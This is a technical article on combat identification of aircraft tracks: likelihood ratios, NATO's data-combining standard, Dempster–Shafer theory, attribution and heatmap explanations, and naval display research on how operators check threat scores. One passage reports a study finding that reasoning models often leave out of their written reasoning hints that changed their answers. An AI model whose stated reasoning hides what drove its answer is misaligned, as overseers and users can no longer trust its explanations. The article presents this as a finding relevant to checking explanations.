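Track A's factor of 10 is the likelihood ratio for getting no valid IFF reply. It assumes that a working interrogator gets valid replies from 90 per cent of friendly aircraft and none from enemy aircraft, which cannot give a valid encrypted reply. The lack of a valid reply is therefore 10 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend (1 ÷ 0.1).

The figure holds only while the interrogator works. If it fails, hostile and non-hostile aircraft alike appear silent, so the ratio is 1. The figure also depends on every non-hostile aircraft being a friend with a transponder. Suppose that one in five of them is a light civil aircraft that never answers. The share of non-hostile aircraft that stays silent is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.28, and the ratio falls to about 3.6. Designers who calculate the ratio for open ocean and use it near a busy coast will overstate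 the threat.

### Two silences with one cause

Track A's score is also based on the assumption that its two silences are independent. Out of 1,000 friendly aircraft, 100 don't answer IFF and 333 don't appear on the data link. If the two silences are unrelated, about 33 aircraft are silent on both. All enemies are silent on both, so the combined ratio is 1,000 ÷ 33, or about 30, which is the product of the separate ratios, 10 and 3.

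Suppose that an electrical fault has silenced both the transponder and the data-link radio on 50 of the 1,000 aircraft, while the totals for each kind of silence stay the same. Among the other 950 aircraft, 50 don't answer IFF and 283 don't appear on the link, with about 15 silent on both by chance. In total, 65 friendly aircraft are silent on both, so the combined ratio is only about 15. Software that still multiplies by 30 counts the electrical fault twice. With the correct ratio, Track A's score is 0.80.

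In the extreme case, every aircraft that doesn't answer IFF has the electrical fault, so the second silence adds no evidence beyond the first and the combined ratio is 10.

The same error can occur with other evidence. Bodenmüller's process multiplies the probabilities from several sensors of the same type. If two ESM receivers use the same library, one wrong entry can produce two matches that look like independent confirmation. Engineers can address this by treating related observations as one and measuring their joint ratio, but they then need records of how often friendly aircraft produce the observations together.

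### NATO's process for combining identification data

NATO has a standard method for this kind of calculation, the Identification Data Combining Process, which appears in *STANAG 4162* (2009). A newer edition has since replaced that one. The 2009 contents list includes a chapter on "fusion options regarding dependencies", so the standard addresses double counting. Published papers explain the main steps of the process, but not the operational probabilities.

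The process starts when a source makes a declaration, such as "AIS data received". A table for that source gives the probability of the declaration for each kind of object the source can distinguish. For AIS, these are a vessel transmitting the data in question, a vessel transmitting different data, and a vessel whose transponder is off or missing. The resulting row of probabilities, called a likelihood vector, describes how well the source performs and doesn't yet include any information about allegiance.

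Another table relates those properties to allegiance. A common version has six classes, with own, enemy and non-aligned forces each divided into civil and military. Engineers can prepare alternative tables for special conditions, such as a jammed radar. The software multiplies the vectors from all sources class by class and applies the expected mix of forces in the area as the prior. The calculation for Tracks A and B is the same, but with only two classes, hostile and not hostile.

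The software also flags a conflict between two sources if one makes a class very likely and the other makes it very unlikely. It checks the combined evidence against the prior in a similar way. Either warning would help an operator who sees a middling score.

Finally, the software recommends an identity by weighing the consequences of mistakes. The table gives invented losses for a track with a 0.89 probability of being hostile.

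| Identity | Loss if the track is an enemy | Loss if it is a friend | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0 | 100 | 11 |
| Suspect | 5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Unknown | 20 | 5 | 18 |

The software recommends "suspect", which has the lowest expected loss. Bodenmüller notes that a rise in the alert state, or an object's entry into a self-defence zone, calls for a different loss table. If the loss for calling an enemy "suspect" rises from 5 to 20, the expected loss for that label becomes about 19, and the software recommends "hostile" even though the evidence is unchanged. An operator who sees a track change from suspect to hostile therefore needs to know whether a new observation or a new loss table caused the change.

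The standard also affects what information ships can share. Tactical data links normally carry final identities, and Bodenmüller points out that the receiving crew can't assess the evidence behind them. He prefers exchanging likelihood vectors, which would let the crew see, for example, that another ship's "hostile" identity rested on a single ESM match.

There is little public evidence of how well the process works. Stroscher and Schneider, in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, describe a prototype that used a draft of the standard to identify aircraft at a German air-control centre, with simulated and live data. They report that imprecise priors caused no problem with known sensors, but that live data differed from the specifications and tuning took intensive testing. They give no error rates. Bodenmüller, who publishes no figures because the data are restricted,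 reports that results from the Airbus systems matched operators' expectations, though software that does so may also repeat operators' mistakes.

### Ignorance and conflict in Dempster–Shafer theory

The odds calculation needs a likelihood ratio for every observation, even if nobody knows how reliable the source is. Dempster–Shafer theory allows some belief to remain undecided. For each source, it divides a total belief of 1 among sets of possible answers, and the share assigned to the set of all answers represents ignorance.

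Suppose an ESM match assigns a belief of 0.6 to "hostile" and 0.4 to "hostile or friendly", which means undecided. The track's position in a friendly corridor assigns 0.5 to "friendly" and 0.5 to "hostile or friendly". The software combines them by multiplying each belief from the match by each belief from the position, and it assigns each product to the answers that both beliefs include.

| | Corridor: friendly, 0.5 | Corridor: undecided, 0.5 |
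|---|---|---|
| ESM: hostile, 0.6 | Conflict, 0.3 | Hostile, 0.3 |
| ESM: undecided, 0.4 | Friendly, 0.2 | Undecided, 0.2 |

"Hostile" and "friendly" share no answer, so their product of 0.3 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest:

belief in A = sum of the products whose shared answers are A ÷ (1 − conflict)

Dividing by 0.7 gives 0.43 for hostile, 0.29 for friendly and 0.29 undecided. The transferable belief model, a variant of the theory, keeps the conflict of 0.3 as a separate value. When a decision requires one probability, it splits the undecided belief equally between hostile and friendly and then rescales, so hostile gets (0.3 + 0.1) ÷ 0.7 = 0.57.

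*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* uses an example by Lotfi Zadeh to show the danger of discarding conflict. One doctor assigns 99 per cent of their belief to a migraine and 1 per cent to a stroke. Another assigns 99 per cent to an allergy and 1 per cent to a stroke. Dempster's rule assigns 100 per cent to a stroke, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors allow. The transferable belief model assigns 99.99 per cent to conflict and only 0.01 per cent to a stroke.

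The article is too harsh in treating the example as a failure of ordinary Bayesian methods too, because the absurd result depends on each doctor giving the other's diagnosis a probability of exactly zero. If each doctor gives 98 per cent to a favourite and 1 per cent to each alternative, and all three diagnoses start out equally likely, the probability of a stroke is about 0.5 per cent under Bayes' theorem, and the rest is split between migraine and allergy. Designers can avoid much of the problem by never setting a probability to zero, though the true answer may still be missing from the list.

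The transferable belief model has another rule for reports that may belong to the wrong track. If either of two reports might be the right one, the software multiplies the weight each report gives to a set of answers and assigns the product to the two sets combined. A report of "hostile" and a report of "friendly" then become "hostile or friendly", so the result keeps the uncertainty about which report belongs to the track.

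Hammond applied Dempster–Shafer methods to a prototype threat model for ships. He considers them more likely than simpler methods to give realistic priorities because they can represent ignorance, but warns that the mathematics is significantly more complex. On a display, an operator can follow a list of doublings more easily than beliefs spread over sets of possibilities.

### Dividing a learned model's score among its inputs

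A neural network has no list of likelihood ratios, so the usual substitute is an attribution, a calculated share of the model's output assigned to one input. Many attribution methods use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley developed in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose a model has *n* inputs, and v(S) is its output when it knows only the inputs in a set S. The Shapley value of input *i* is:

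φᵢ = sum over all sets S without *i* of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and *i*) − v(S)]

The second bracket is the change in output from adding input *i* to S. The first bracket weights that change so that the sum is an average over every order in which the inputs could be added. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and ! means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.

Suppose a model scores a track at 0.1 with no information, 0.2 with speed alone, 0.2 with height alone and 0.8 with both. Adding speed first raises the score by 0.1, and adding it after height raises the score by 0.6. Speed's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.35. Height's is also 0.35, and the two values add up to the full rise from 0.1 to 0.8.

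If the height reading turned out to be wrong, the score would fall from 0.8 to 0.2, because speed has little effect without height. An operator could easily misread "height: +0.35" and expect the score to fall only to 0.45. Track A's log odds avoid this problem because each observation adds the same amount in any order. If an unavailable observation counts as zero, Track A's Shapley values are the doublings in the table.

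Twenty inputs form more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them. A common method of treating an input as unknown is to replace it with values from other tracks, which can create impossible objects such as a helicopter flying at 300 m/s. The model's output for such an object may be meaningless, but it still affects the attribution.

### Heatmaps and the whaling ship

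For a camera image, the explanation is usually a saliency map, a heatmap that highlights the areas that most affected the score for a given class. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB demonstrate this with a photograph of a whaling ship. Their classifier, trained on the 20 classes with the most entries in the Jane's Fighting Ships database, scored the ship at 28 per cent for training ship and 20 per cent for patrol boat.

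They then used RISE, which covers random parts of the image many times and records the classifier's score for each version. RISE averages the patterns of covered and uncovered areas, giving more weight to those that scored highly, to produce a heatmap of the parts of the image that support a class. For the patrol boat, the heatmap highlighted the harpoon at the bow. For the training ship, which the white paper treats as a civilian class, it highlighted the rigging.

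In the white paper's submarine scenario, the officer zooms in on the bow, recognises a whaling harpoon and concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat. The submarine dives to avoid a collision. The heatmap shows the officer where to look, but the officer has to know what a whaling harpoon is.

This example was chosen for the white paper as an illustration, and the paper does not measure how often such heatmaps help or mislead officers. The example is also favourable, because the classifier's low scores warned the officer that something was wrong. A high score for an unfamiliar ship would give no such warning, and the officer might never open the heatmap.

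### Evidence the model used and explanations made afterwards

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what produced the score. A faithful explanation can still describe a mistake, such as a classifier misidentifying a harpoon as a gun. An explanation can also be plausible but unfaithful if it cites a feature that an expert would find convincing but that had little effect on the score.

The list of likelihood ratios for Track A shows how the software reached its score, because the software adds up those ratios to get it. The ratios may still be wrong. An explanation generated after a neural network has produced a score may not show how the network reached it, so engineers have to test whether it does.

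A simple way to test a supposed cause is to change it and run the model again. If the harpoon raised the whaling ship's patrol-boat score, covering it in the image should lower that score more than covering an equal area elsewhere. The white paper does not report this check. However, a grey patch on a ship is unlike anything in the training images and may change the score for that reason alone.

Another test changes the model instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained values inside image classifiers with random ones. This destroyed what the classifiers had learned, so a heatmap that reflected that learning should have changed completely. Some heatmap methods gave nearly the same picture as before because they were largely tracing edges in the image. A heatmap that outlines a ship's gun may therefore reflect edges in the photograph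 more than what the classifier has learned.

Some newer systems compare two explanations. *CyTReX* (Popoola, Bhattacharya and Govindarasu, 2026) describes one for cyberattacks on electricity networks. The information it collects resembles that in a threat display. For each alert, the system assembles the detection, Shapley-based attributions, simplified rules that imitate the classifier, related threat intelligence and the origin of each item. A language model uses this material to write ranked explanations of the alert, with notes on missing evidence.

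CyTReX checks whether the attributions and the simplified rules agree:

agreement = 0.45 × overlap + 0.10 × direction + 0.45 × coverage

Overlap measures whether both pick out the same features, and coverage measures how many of the rules' features appear among the top attributions. Direction measures whether both show a feature pushing the result the same way. CyTReX combines this agreement with a measure of the rules' quality to get a verification figure, V, and then adjusts the classifier's confidence:

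verified confidence = original confidence × (0.5 + 0.5 × V)

A confidence of 0.89 with a V of 0.6 becomes 0.71. Popoola and colleagues chose the weights themselves and left testing alternatives to future work, so 0.71 is not a calibrated probability.

CyTReX deducts only 0.10 for complete disagreement about direction, which would be too little for a naval display. If one explanation showed low altitude raising a threat score and the other showed it lowering the score, the operator would not know whether altitude was evidence for or against a threat. Agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness, since both explanations can miss the same cause.

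Popoola and colleagues report that adding these components made the language model's explanations more specific and easier to trace to evidence. Their test was narrow, comparing five versions of the system on the same representative batch of alerts. An explanation can also cite real items from the record without showing which ones influenced the classifier's score.

Tests of language models suggest that this gap can be large. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Newer models may do better, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from classifying radar tracks. But if a combat system used a language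 model to explain why a track was hostile, the crew would still need the detections, with their times and sensor health, to check the explanation.

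## Laying out the evidence on the operator's display

A combat system can hold dozens of readings on one track, and an operator may have less than a minute to look at them. The display designer has to decide which evidence to show, in what order, beside which score, and how much to leave hidden until the operator asks for it. US Navy researchers worked on these choices from the 1980s to the early 2000s and tested some of their designs with experienced officers.

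### Matching each condition to a reading

*Alerting, Explanation, and Knowledge Acquisition for a Naval Threat Assessment Expert System* (Gadbois, 1988) describes CAT (Command Action Team), a program that warned the tactical watch officer on a command ship about dangerous situations. The officer defined a situation as a set of conditions, and CAT issued a warning when the track data met all of them, without calculating a threat score.

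In Gadbois's example, the officer wanted a warning about any two platforms of the same category that were close enough to intercept and would pass within 200 nautical miles. The warning gave a title, the time and the names of the two ships. If the officer asked for an explanation, CAT printed each condition with the reading that met it, the time of the reading and a confidence level of high, medium or low.

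An officer can check this layout quickly, because "within 200 nautical miles" is directly above "150 nautical miles, high confidence". But the second ship's reading was 130 nautical miles with low confidence. The warning left out the confidence levels, so an officer who didn't open the explanation would have had no reason to doubt that reading. A serious weakness in the evidence should therefore appear beside the score.

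CAT could also trace a conclusion back through all the rules and data behind it. Programmers used these traces to find faults, but the traces were too fragmented for the typical user, and most users didn't ask for that much detail. Gadbois based the standard explanation on the conditions because the officer had written them and knew what they meant. An operator who uses a neural network hasn't written any conditions, so the display has to use other familiar terms, such as the cues officers use to judge a contact.

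CAT saved the text of each explanation when it issued the warning, because it deleted readings as they went out of date. A threat display should also save the explanation whenever a score changes sharply. Otherwise an operator who looks 20 seconds later will see only the current readings, which may not include the one that caused the change.

CAT checked that all the readings were in its memory together, but not that they had been true at the same time. If one hostile ship left an area before another arrived, CAT could still warn about a pair of ships. The officer could catch this mistake by comparing the times in the explanation.

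Gadbois also wanted users to be able to ask why a warning had not appeared. Operators need the same option for low scores, because a display that explains only high scores does not help them with the five hostile tracks that the classifier in the earlier example failed to flag.

### Evidence for and against in the TADMUS display

The Navy began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme after the Vincennes shot down an airliner. The programme's researchers built a prototype display for the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, based on how these officers already made decisions.

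*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) cites an analysis of how officers assess a situation. In 87 per cent of the information exchanges, the officers compared events with ones they had seen before. In another 12 per cent, they constructed a story to explain what they were seeing. In tests with the displays then in use, experienced teams confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered descending aircraft as climbing, and sometimes kept their first assessment despite new information.

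The prototype had panels for both ways of thinking. The upper half of the screen was for quick decisions and showed the track's current readings, a plot of its past movement and the planned responses. The lower half had a list of the most urgent tracks and more detailed evidence about the selected track.

In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison distinguish a status display, which shows what is known about a situation, from a command display, which recommends an action without giving the reasons. An officer who sees only "engage" has to work out why. The TADMUS designers mostly chose status displays and let officers call up the raw data for any contact.

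The "Basis for Assessment" panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a track as a potential threat, a non-threat or unknown. It also showed which data were missing and which assumptions the officer would have to make to accept the assessment. The officer could then see how well the same data supported a different assessment.

The list of assumptions includes things no sensor has reported. Morrison and colleagues give the example of a track that is a threat only if it is carrying a weapon. An officer who sees that this is an assumption can send a friendly aircraft to look. A list of evidence for and against might never prompt that check, because the software has no observation about weapons to list.

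The designers also hoped to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief. Hutchins and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Barnett, Perrin and Walrath that found this bias and several others among trained naval personnel doing their normal air-defence work.

Before the main evaluation, Rummel (1995), in *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, interviewed experienced officers about seven proposed windows. One, called SABER, had much the same purpose as Basis for Assessment and showed hypotheses with their evidence and assumptions. Another compared a track's readings with those typical of airliners, fighters, helicopters and other types. Rummel showed the officers several versions of this window, including a graph of altitude against speed with an outlined area for each type, and a grid with colours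 for fit, misfit and uncertain.

Rummel recommended showing officers a comprehensive list of evidence, without blocks of letters and numbers, and the raw data so they could verify the information. He sorted the participants into analysts, "validaters" and reluctant users, and one participant preferred an arrangement with no SABER window. These differences are a good reason to let operators open the full evidence when they want it, as long as the most important items are always visible.

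### How the TADMUS prototype performed

Eight expert teams tested the prototype in a simulated CIC. Each team completed four peacekeeping scenarios near a coast, two with its normal displays alone and two with the prototype as well. The scenarios had many tracks in a short time, and many of these were ambiguous. The researchers gave the teams training and two practice runs, and balanced the order of the scenarios and conditions.

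The table gives the main results. Five independent experts had decided which contacts were critical, and another group of experts judged the teams' actions against the rules of engagement.

| Measure | Result with the prototype | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| Critical contacts named early and midway through the scenario | More | p < 0.05 |
| Critical contacts named late in the scenario | About the same | |
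| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | More | p < 0.05 |
| Warnings to tracks and use of targeting radar on them | No difference | |
| Rate of messages exchanging sensor data | Lower | t(15) = 2.16, p < 0.05 |
| Share of messages about critical contacts | Slightly higher, not significant | t(15) = 0.96 |

Observers checked once a minute whether each officer was attending to the prototype, and the officer was attending in 66 per cent of the checks. Officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 and its ease of use at 4.16 out of 5.

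These results are encouraging because they come from people who do the job and include actions as well as opinions. Earlier recognition of critical contacts is particularly valuable because it leaves more time for checks. But the teams tested an earlier version of the prototype than the one Morrison and colleagues describe in most detail, and the researchers lacked the resources to measure the effect of each panel. The improvement may have come mainly from the plot of past movement, or from having more information on screen without needing to ask a colleague.

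The officers used the upper half of the display most. They said that Basis for Assessment gave them important information that was not readily available in existing systems, and that it helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. They also rated it highly for helping them avoid attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft. Preventing those attacks is the panel's most important purpose, but the reported results do not compare how often teams made such mistakes with and without it. Later experiments on transparency, mostly in other settings, measured more directly whether people reject wrong advice.

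Morrison and colleagues dropped the panel that compared each track with typical values, because officers did not like it much or use it as intended. The panel used coloured squares to show how closely the readings fitted known threats. However, Hutchins and colleagues report that officers liked having the detailed values behind the squares. For example, an officer could point at the square for radar emissions and read the radar's name, the aircraft that carries it and the associated missile, without interrupting the ESM operator. The detailed values may therefore have been more useful than the software's judgement of how well the readings fitted.

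Such a verdict can be unhelpful, as the example of altitude shows. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) write in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* that officers generally do not consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet a threat and are more concerned about one below 10,000 feet. Many aircraft fly between these heights, where altitude alone does little to show whether they are a threat. A square marked "uncertain" would look the same for an aircraft descending through 15,000 feet and one that had stayed at that height for an hour.

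### The cues officers use

Experienced Navy personnel thought the TADMUS method of ranking threats was too simple, so the researchers studied how air-defence crews rate aircraft. *Air Threat Assessment*, a 2002 paper by Liebhaber and Feher, summarises the studies. The participants averaged three and a half years' experience in air-defence roles at sea on Aegis ships.

The researchers identified 18 cues, of which a participant typically used between 6 and 13 for an aircraft. They gave a cue more weight if participants used it often and early. In order of weight, the top six were:

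1. the aircraft's origin
2. its IFF response
3. intelligence reports
4. altitude
5. closeness to a civil air route
6. radar emissions detected by ESM

The weights describe which cues officers look at, and these may not be the most informative ones. A cue that officers check first can have a likelihood ratio close to 1, as a closing course does near an airport. Displaying cues in the officers' usual order would make them easy to find, but it could also preserve a habit of checking less informative cues first.

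Officers appeared to begin with a template, a set of expectations about one type of aircraft. The template for an airliner, for example, includes a range of normal altitudes and a low starting threat rating. The better the aircraft's readings fitted the template, the lower the officer's threat rating tended to be. An unexpected reading on one of the six main cues was likely to change the rating. The number of cues an officer examined was unrelated to the rating.

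When a reading conflicted with the template, officers explained it away in about 36 per cent of cases, either by attributing it to another cause or by suggesting an intention that would account for it. Some of these explanations may have been right, since transponders sometimes break. But Liebhaber and Feher found no evidence that officers switched templates when the data conflicted with the first one.

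There is a strong argument for showing the main alternative explanation as well as the evidence against the current one. An officer who thinks an aircraft is an attacker can explain away a steady altitude, a civil transponder reply and a position on an air route one at a time. If the display also shows that an airliner would produce all three, the officer can compare how well each explanation fits the evidence as a whole.

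The researchers turned their findings into an algorithm that rates each track from 1 to 7. It starts with the template's rating and adjusts it for each cue. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and 500 knots adds 1.8. The algorithm's ratings had a correlation of 0.708 with those of 17 experienced participants (p = 0.022), and it performed within the range of variation among them.

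That correlation is imprecise. If the researchers used the usual two-sided test, a p value of 0.022 implies that the correlation comes from only about ten data points, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.93. In addition, the comparison measures agreement with officers, not accuracy.

### Liebhaber and Feher's proposed display

Liebhaber and Feher wrote seven display guidelines based on these studies, earlier TADMUS work and conversations with air-defence officers. They proposed a small window that opens on the map near the selected track. The window shows the track's number, type and bearing, how its threat rating has changed, and any earlier track numbers for the same aircraft.

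The operator can expand the window to see all the evidence that goes into the rating. The cues run down the left side, from most to least important, and the display dims all but the top six. The middle of the three columns next to them contains the raw readings, such as "speed = 230 knots". Bars in the left column show how much each reading raised the rating, and bars in the right column show how much each lowered it. A separate list ranks all the tracks from most to least threatening.

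The guidelines also require the display to list the same cues that the algorithm uses, so that the explanation matches how it calculates the score. This is much easier with a rule-based algorithm like this one than with a neural network.

Liebhaber and Feher write that each bar should show both how far a reading is from its expected value and the reading's effect on the threat rating, but these can differ greatly. For example, an aircraft may be flying at an unusual speed that is equally common among friends and enemies. The bar would be long if it showed deviation but would have no length if it showed effect. Since the operator is checking the score, the bar should show the effect.

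The window also omits assumptions and missing data, which the Basis for Assessment panel listed. It improves on that panel by showing the strength of each piece of evidence, but an operator would not learn from it that nobody has tried to radio the aircraft.

Many of the officers' preferences behind the guidelines come from personal communications, with no count of how many officers agreed. Liebhaber and Feher state that their guidelines cover only what the display should contain, and that a usability study would still be needed to settle its look and feel. Their proposal is a well-informed starting point, but there is no evidence yet that it improves decisions.

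### Complete lists and crowded screens

Liebhaber and Feher wanted the display to list every cue so that officers would not depend too much on a few, but a long list takes time to read. If an operator needs two seconds for each row, a list of five cues takes 10 seconds and a list of 18 takes 36, which is most of the 50 seconds available in the earlier example of a subsonic missile.

The TADMUS results also support a short first view. Officers spent most of their time with the panels for quick decisions, and they found panels that were mostly text harder to use, particularly the list of alerts. But a short list can leave out evidence that would change the operator's mind. If the display shows only the three largest items and all three support a hostile identity, there will appear to be no evidence against that identity.

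A better rule is to choose the supporting evidence and the counter-evidence separately. The first view should always include the strongest item of each, along with any fault in a sensor that contributed to the score. The remaining items can appear when the operator opens the full list. The display should also state how many items it has left out, so that the operator does not mistake a short list for a complete one.

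Crew members also need different amounts of detail. The tactical action officer may need one line about an ESM match, while the ESM operator needs the signal measurements and the library entry. Miller (1993), in *User Interface Design and Evaluation of a Shipboard Electronic Warfare Console*, tested new console designs for the ESM operator's work. Two of them combined an on-screen library with a graph of the signal's properties, range information, new icons and more colour. Operators using these two designs processed twice as many radar signals as with the existing console and reported less than half the workload.

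These gains are large, but Miller changed many features at once, so we can't tell how much the library contributed. His first experiment tested three of the other changes separately, using a performance measure that combined time, errors and workload. Adding range to a display that had shown only bearing improved performance by 60 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for colour and 15 per cent for new icons. For this task, at least, adding information about the source of the signal helped much more than drawing the display more clearly.

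### The order of the evidence

The order of the observations does not change the result of the odds calculation used for Track A, but it can affect people's judgements. Liebhaber and Feher cite two studies that found this effect in air-defence officers, one of US Army Patriot officers by Adelman and colleagues (1996) and one of US Navy officers by Perrin and colleagues (2001). Liebhaber and Feher do not report the size or direction of either effect, so we cannot tell from these citations whether the first or the last item has more influence.

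They still recommend listing the most important cues first, because officers expect this order and it helps them build an explanation. They accept that the order will not stop officers from relying too much on the first few cues. They propose the bars partly to counter this, since an officer can see from a short bar that the first cue had little effect.

A display can rank cues by importance in two ways. A fixed order, such as the one officers normally use, keeps IFF in the same place for every track, so an experienced operator can find it without reading the list. An order based on each cue's effect on the score puts the strongest evidence for the current track at the top, but rows can change places while the operator is reading them.

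Fixed positions seem better for the full list, which operators will use often and need to search quickly. The short first view can list evidence in order of effect because it has only a few rows. Supporting evidence and counter-evidence should be side by side, since placing one below the other means most operators will read the same one first. Even then, people who read left to right will usually start with the left column. Designers can test for this by showing comparable groups of officers the same evidence with the columns swapped. If the groups rate the track differently, the layout is affecting their judgement.

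### Words, numbers and bars beside the score

Liebhaber and Feher recommend labelling the threat rating high, medium or low and showing it as a graphic, without a number. The officers they consulted thought a number would make a subjective rating look more accurate than it could be. Liebhaber and Feher also cite research in which people found words easier to understand than numbers and made better value judgements with graphics.

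The officers' objection is sound for a rating from 1 to 7 that combines many judgements. It is weaker for a calibrated probability, which has a meaning that testers can check. Suppose "high" covers every probability above two-thirds. A track at 0.70 has odds of about 2 to 1 of being hostile, and a track at 0.98 has odds of 49 to 1, yet both are labelled "high". A rise from 0.66 to 0.68, however, changes the label from "medium" to "high".

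Two probabilities that are both shown as "high" can lead to different recommended identities. With the first set of invented losses in the previous section, the expected loss for a hostile probability of *p* is 100 × (1 − *p*) for the label "hostile" and 5*p* + 10 × (1 − *p*) for "suspect". The two are equal when *p* is about 0.95, so the software recommends "suspect" at 0.89 and "hostile" at 0.96. An operator who sees only "high" in both cases can't tell why the recommendation changed.

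One officer may take the word "high" on a display to mean more likely than not, while another may take it to mean almost certain. Designers can avoid this by giving each word a fixed probability range, which crews then learn to use in training. They can also put the probability next to the word if testing has shown that it is calibrated. Otherwise, the display should show a word or a bar without the number.

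Showing the score's history recovers some of the precision lost when the score is reduced to a verbal label. Liebhaber and Feher's window plots past ratings on all seven levels, although the label has only three, so an operator can see a steady rise before the label changes. The history should also mark the observation that caused each large change, because a rise caused by a new radar match needs a different check from one caused by an expired friendly data-link report.

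### A compact panel for Track A

The earlier designs can be combined in a panel for Track A, the inbound aircraft with a score of 0.89. The readings below are invented. Before the operator asks for more, the panel shows three lines:

- **Assessment:** suspect; probability of being hostile 0.89 (high), up from 0.67 when the software recognised the speed and altitude profile 15 seconds ago.
- **Main evidence:** no IFF reply. **Main counter-evidence:** inside a friendly recovery corridor.
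- **More:** three other items; no sensor faults detected.

The first line shows the recommended identity and the probability separately. It leaves out urgency, which the main display can show as the time until the aircraft reaches weapon range. The second line shows one item of evidence for the recommended identity and one against, even though the supporting evidence is stronger overall.

When the operator opens the panel, the full list of evidence appears. The screen would show supporting evidence and counter-evidence in separate columns with bars, but the table combines them. For each item, the table gives the reading behind it and the score the track would have without that item.

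| Item | Reading and source check | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| No IFF reply (for) | Two attempts, the last 8 seconds ago; two other aircraft replied within the past minute | 0.44 |
| Speed and altitude profile (for) | 220 m/s, descending at 12 m/s; 10 radar updates in 40 seconds | 0.67 |
| Closing course (for) | Will pass within 2 km; last radar update 4 seconds ago | 0.73 |
| No data-link report (for) | Link working; last message 3 seconds ago | 0.73 |
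| Friendly recovery corridor (against) | Inside the corridor; plan issued this morning | 0.98 |

Few operators could quickly interpret the doublings in the original calculation, so the last column replaces them. It shows that a fault in IFF would matter most. The display includes replies from other aircraft because they suggest that the ship's own interrogator is working, though they don't prove that this aircraft's transponder is working.

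Removing one item of evidence at a time can be misleading when two items may share a cause, as Track A's missing IFF reply and missing data-link report may. With both items removed, the score would be 0.21, so the panel should have a separate row that shows the effect of removing them together.

Two short lines below the list are taken from the TADMUS approach. One states the main assumption, that the two silences have separate causes. The other names what the crew has not checked, here a radio call and the civil flight plans. "No reply" and "not checked" need different wording and symbols, because "no reply" means the crew tried and got no answer, while "not checked" means nobody has tried.

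The panel can also suggest the most useful next check, which for Track A is another IFF interrogation. A button beside the suggestion would let the operator send the interrogation from the panel.

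## Checking, challenging and overriding a score

An operator who doubts Track A's score of 0.89 can follow six steps to decide how to identify the aircraft. Some steps come from published military doctrine, and others are inferences from research on how officers test their first judgement. The sequence as a whole is untested.

| Step | Track A | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find what drives the score | The missing IFF reply | Inferred from research |
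| 2. Check that source's health and age | Is the interrogator working? | Doctrine for data links, inferred for IFF |
| 3. Look for counter-evidence and missing evidence | In a friendly corridor; no radio call yet | Inferred from research |
| 4. Name the best innocent explanation | A returning friendly jet with an electrical fault | Inferred from research |
| 5. Seek one independent observation | A visual check by a friendly fighter | Doctrine for the checks, inferred for the choice between them |
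| 6. Accept, change or suspend the identity and tell the team | Keep "suspect" or change it | Doctrine |

To suspend an identity is to return the track to "pending" or "unknown" while the checks continue.

Most of the research basis comes from interviews with active-duty naval officers. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, analysed nine incidents in which officers had to decide whether to engage a contact of unknown intent. Experienced officers recognised a familiar pattern quickly and then looked for faults in the evidence for it. They tended to look first for gaps, then for conflicts, and then for unexamined assumptions. With a threat score, it makes sense to check one assumption first, that the main source is working, because the panel can show this at a glance and a single fault may affect many tracks.

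### Checking the main source

Track A's score depends most on the missing IFF reply, so the operator first checks the interrogator. The panel notes that other aircraft have replied, but this is weaker evidence that the interrogator is working if they were on the opposite side of the ship from Track A, because a fault may affect only one direction.

US doctrine has a similar routine for data links. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air Control Communication* (2024), a manual shared by the US armed services, covers air controllers on cruisers and destroyers. It requires routine checks of Link 16, with a fault report after three failed attempts. If a fighter is not receiving accurate surveillance data, the controller should confirm that they are both referring to the same aircraft before the fighter targets it.

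The factor of 10 for a missing reply assumes a working interrogator, with which friends stay silent only 10 per cent of the time. With a broken one, they always appear silent. If *w* is the probability that the interrogator works, then:

IFF factor = 1 ÷ (0.1 × w + 1 − w)

With a 50 per cent chance that it works, the factor is 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. Software that averaged the factors 10 and 1 would use 5.5 and show a score of 0.81, when the correct score is 0.59.

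| State of the equipment | IFF factor | Data-link factor | Track A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both working | 10 | 3 | 0.89 |
| Interrogator 90 per cent likely to work | 5.3 | 3 | 0.81 |
| Interrogator 50 per cent likely to work | 1.8 | 3 | 0.59 |
| Interrogator down | 1 | 3 | 0.44 |
| Interrogator and data link down | 1 | 1 | 0.21 |

Even a 10 per cent chance of a fault nearly halves the IFF factor, because friends seldom fail to reply when the interrogator works. The last row is realistic, since equipment faults were among the problems aboard USS Gettysburg in 2024.

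When the score falls to 0.44, the panel should show "IFF evidence removed" beside it, so that nobody thinks a friendly reply caused the fall.

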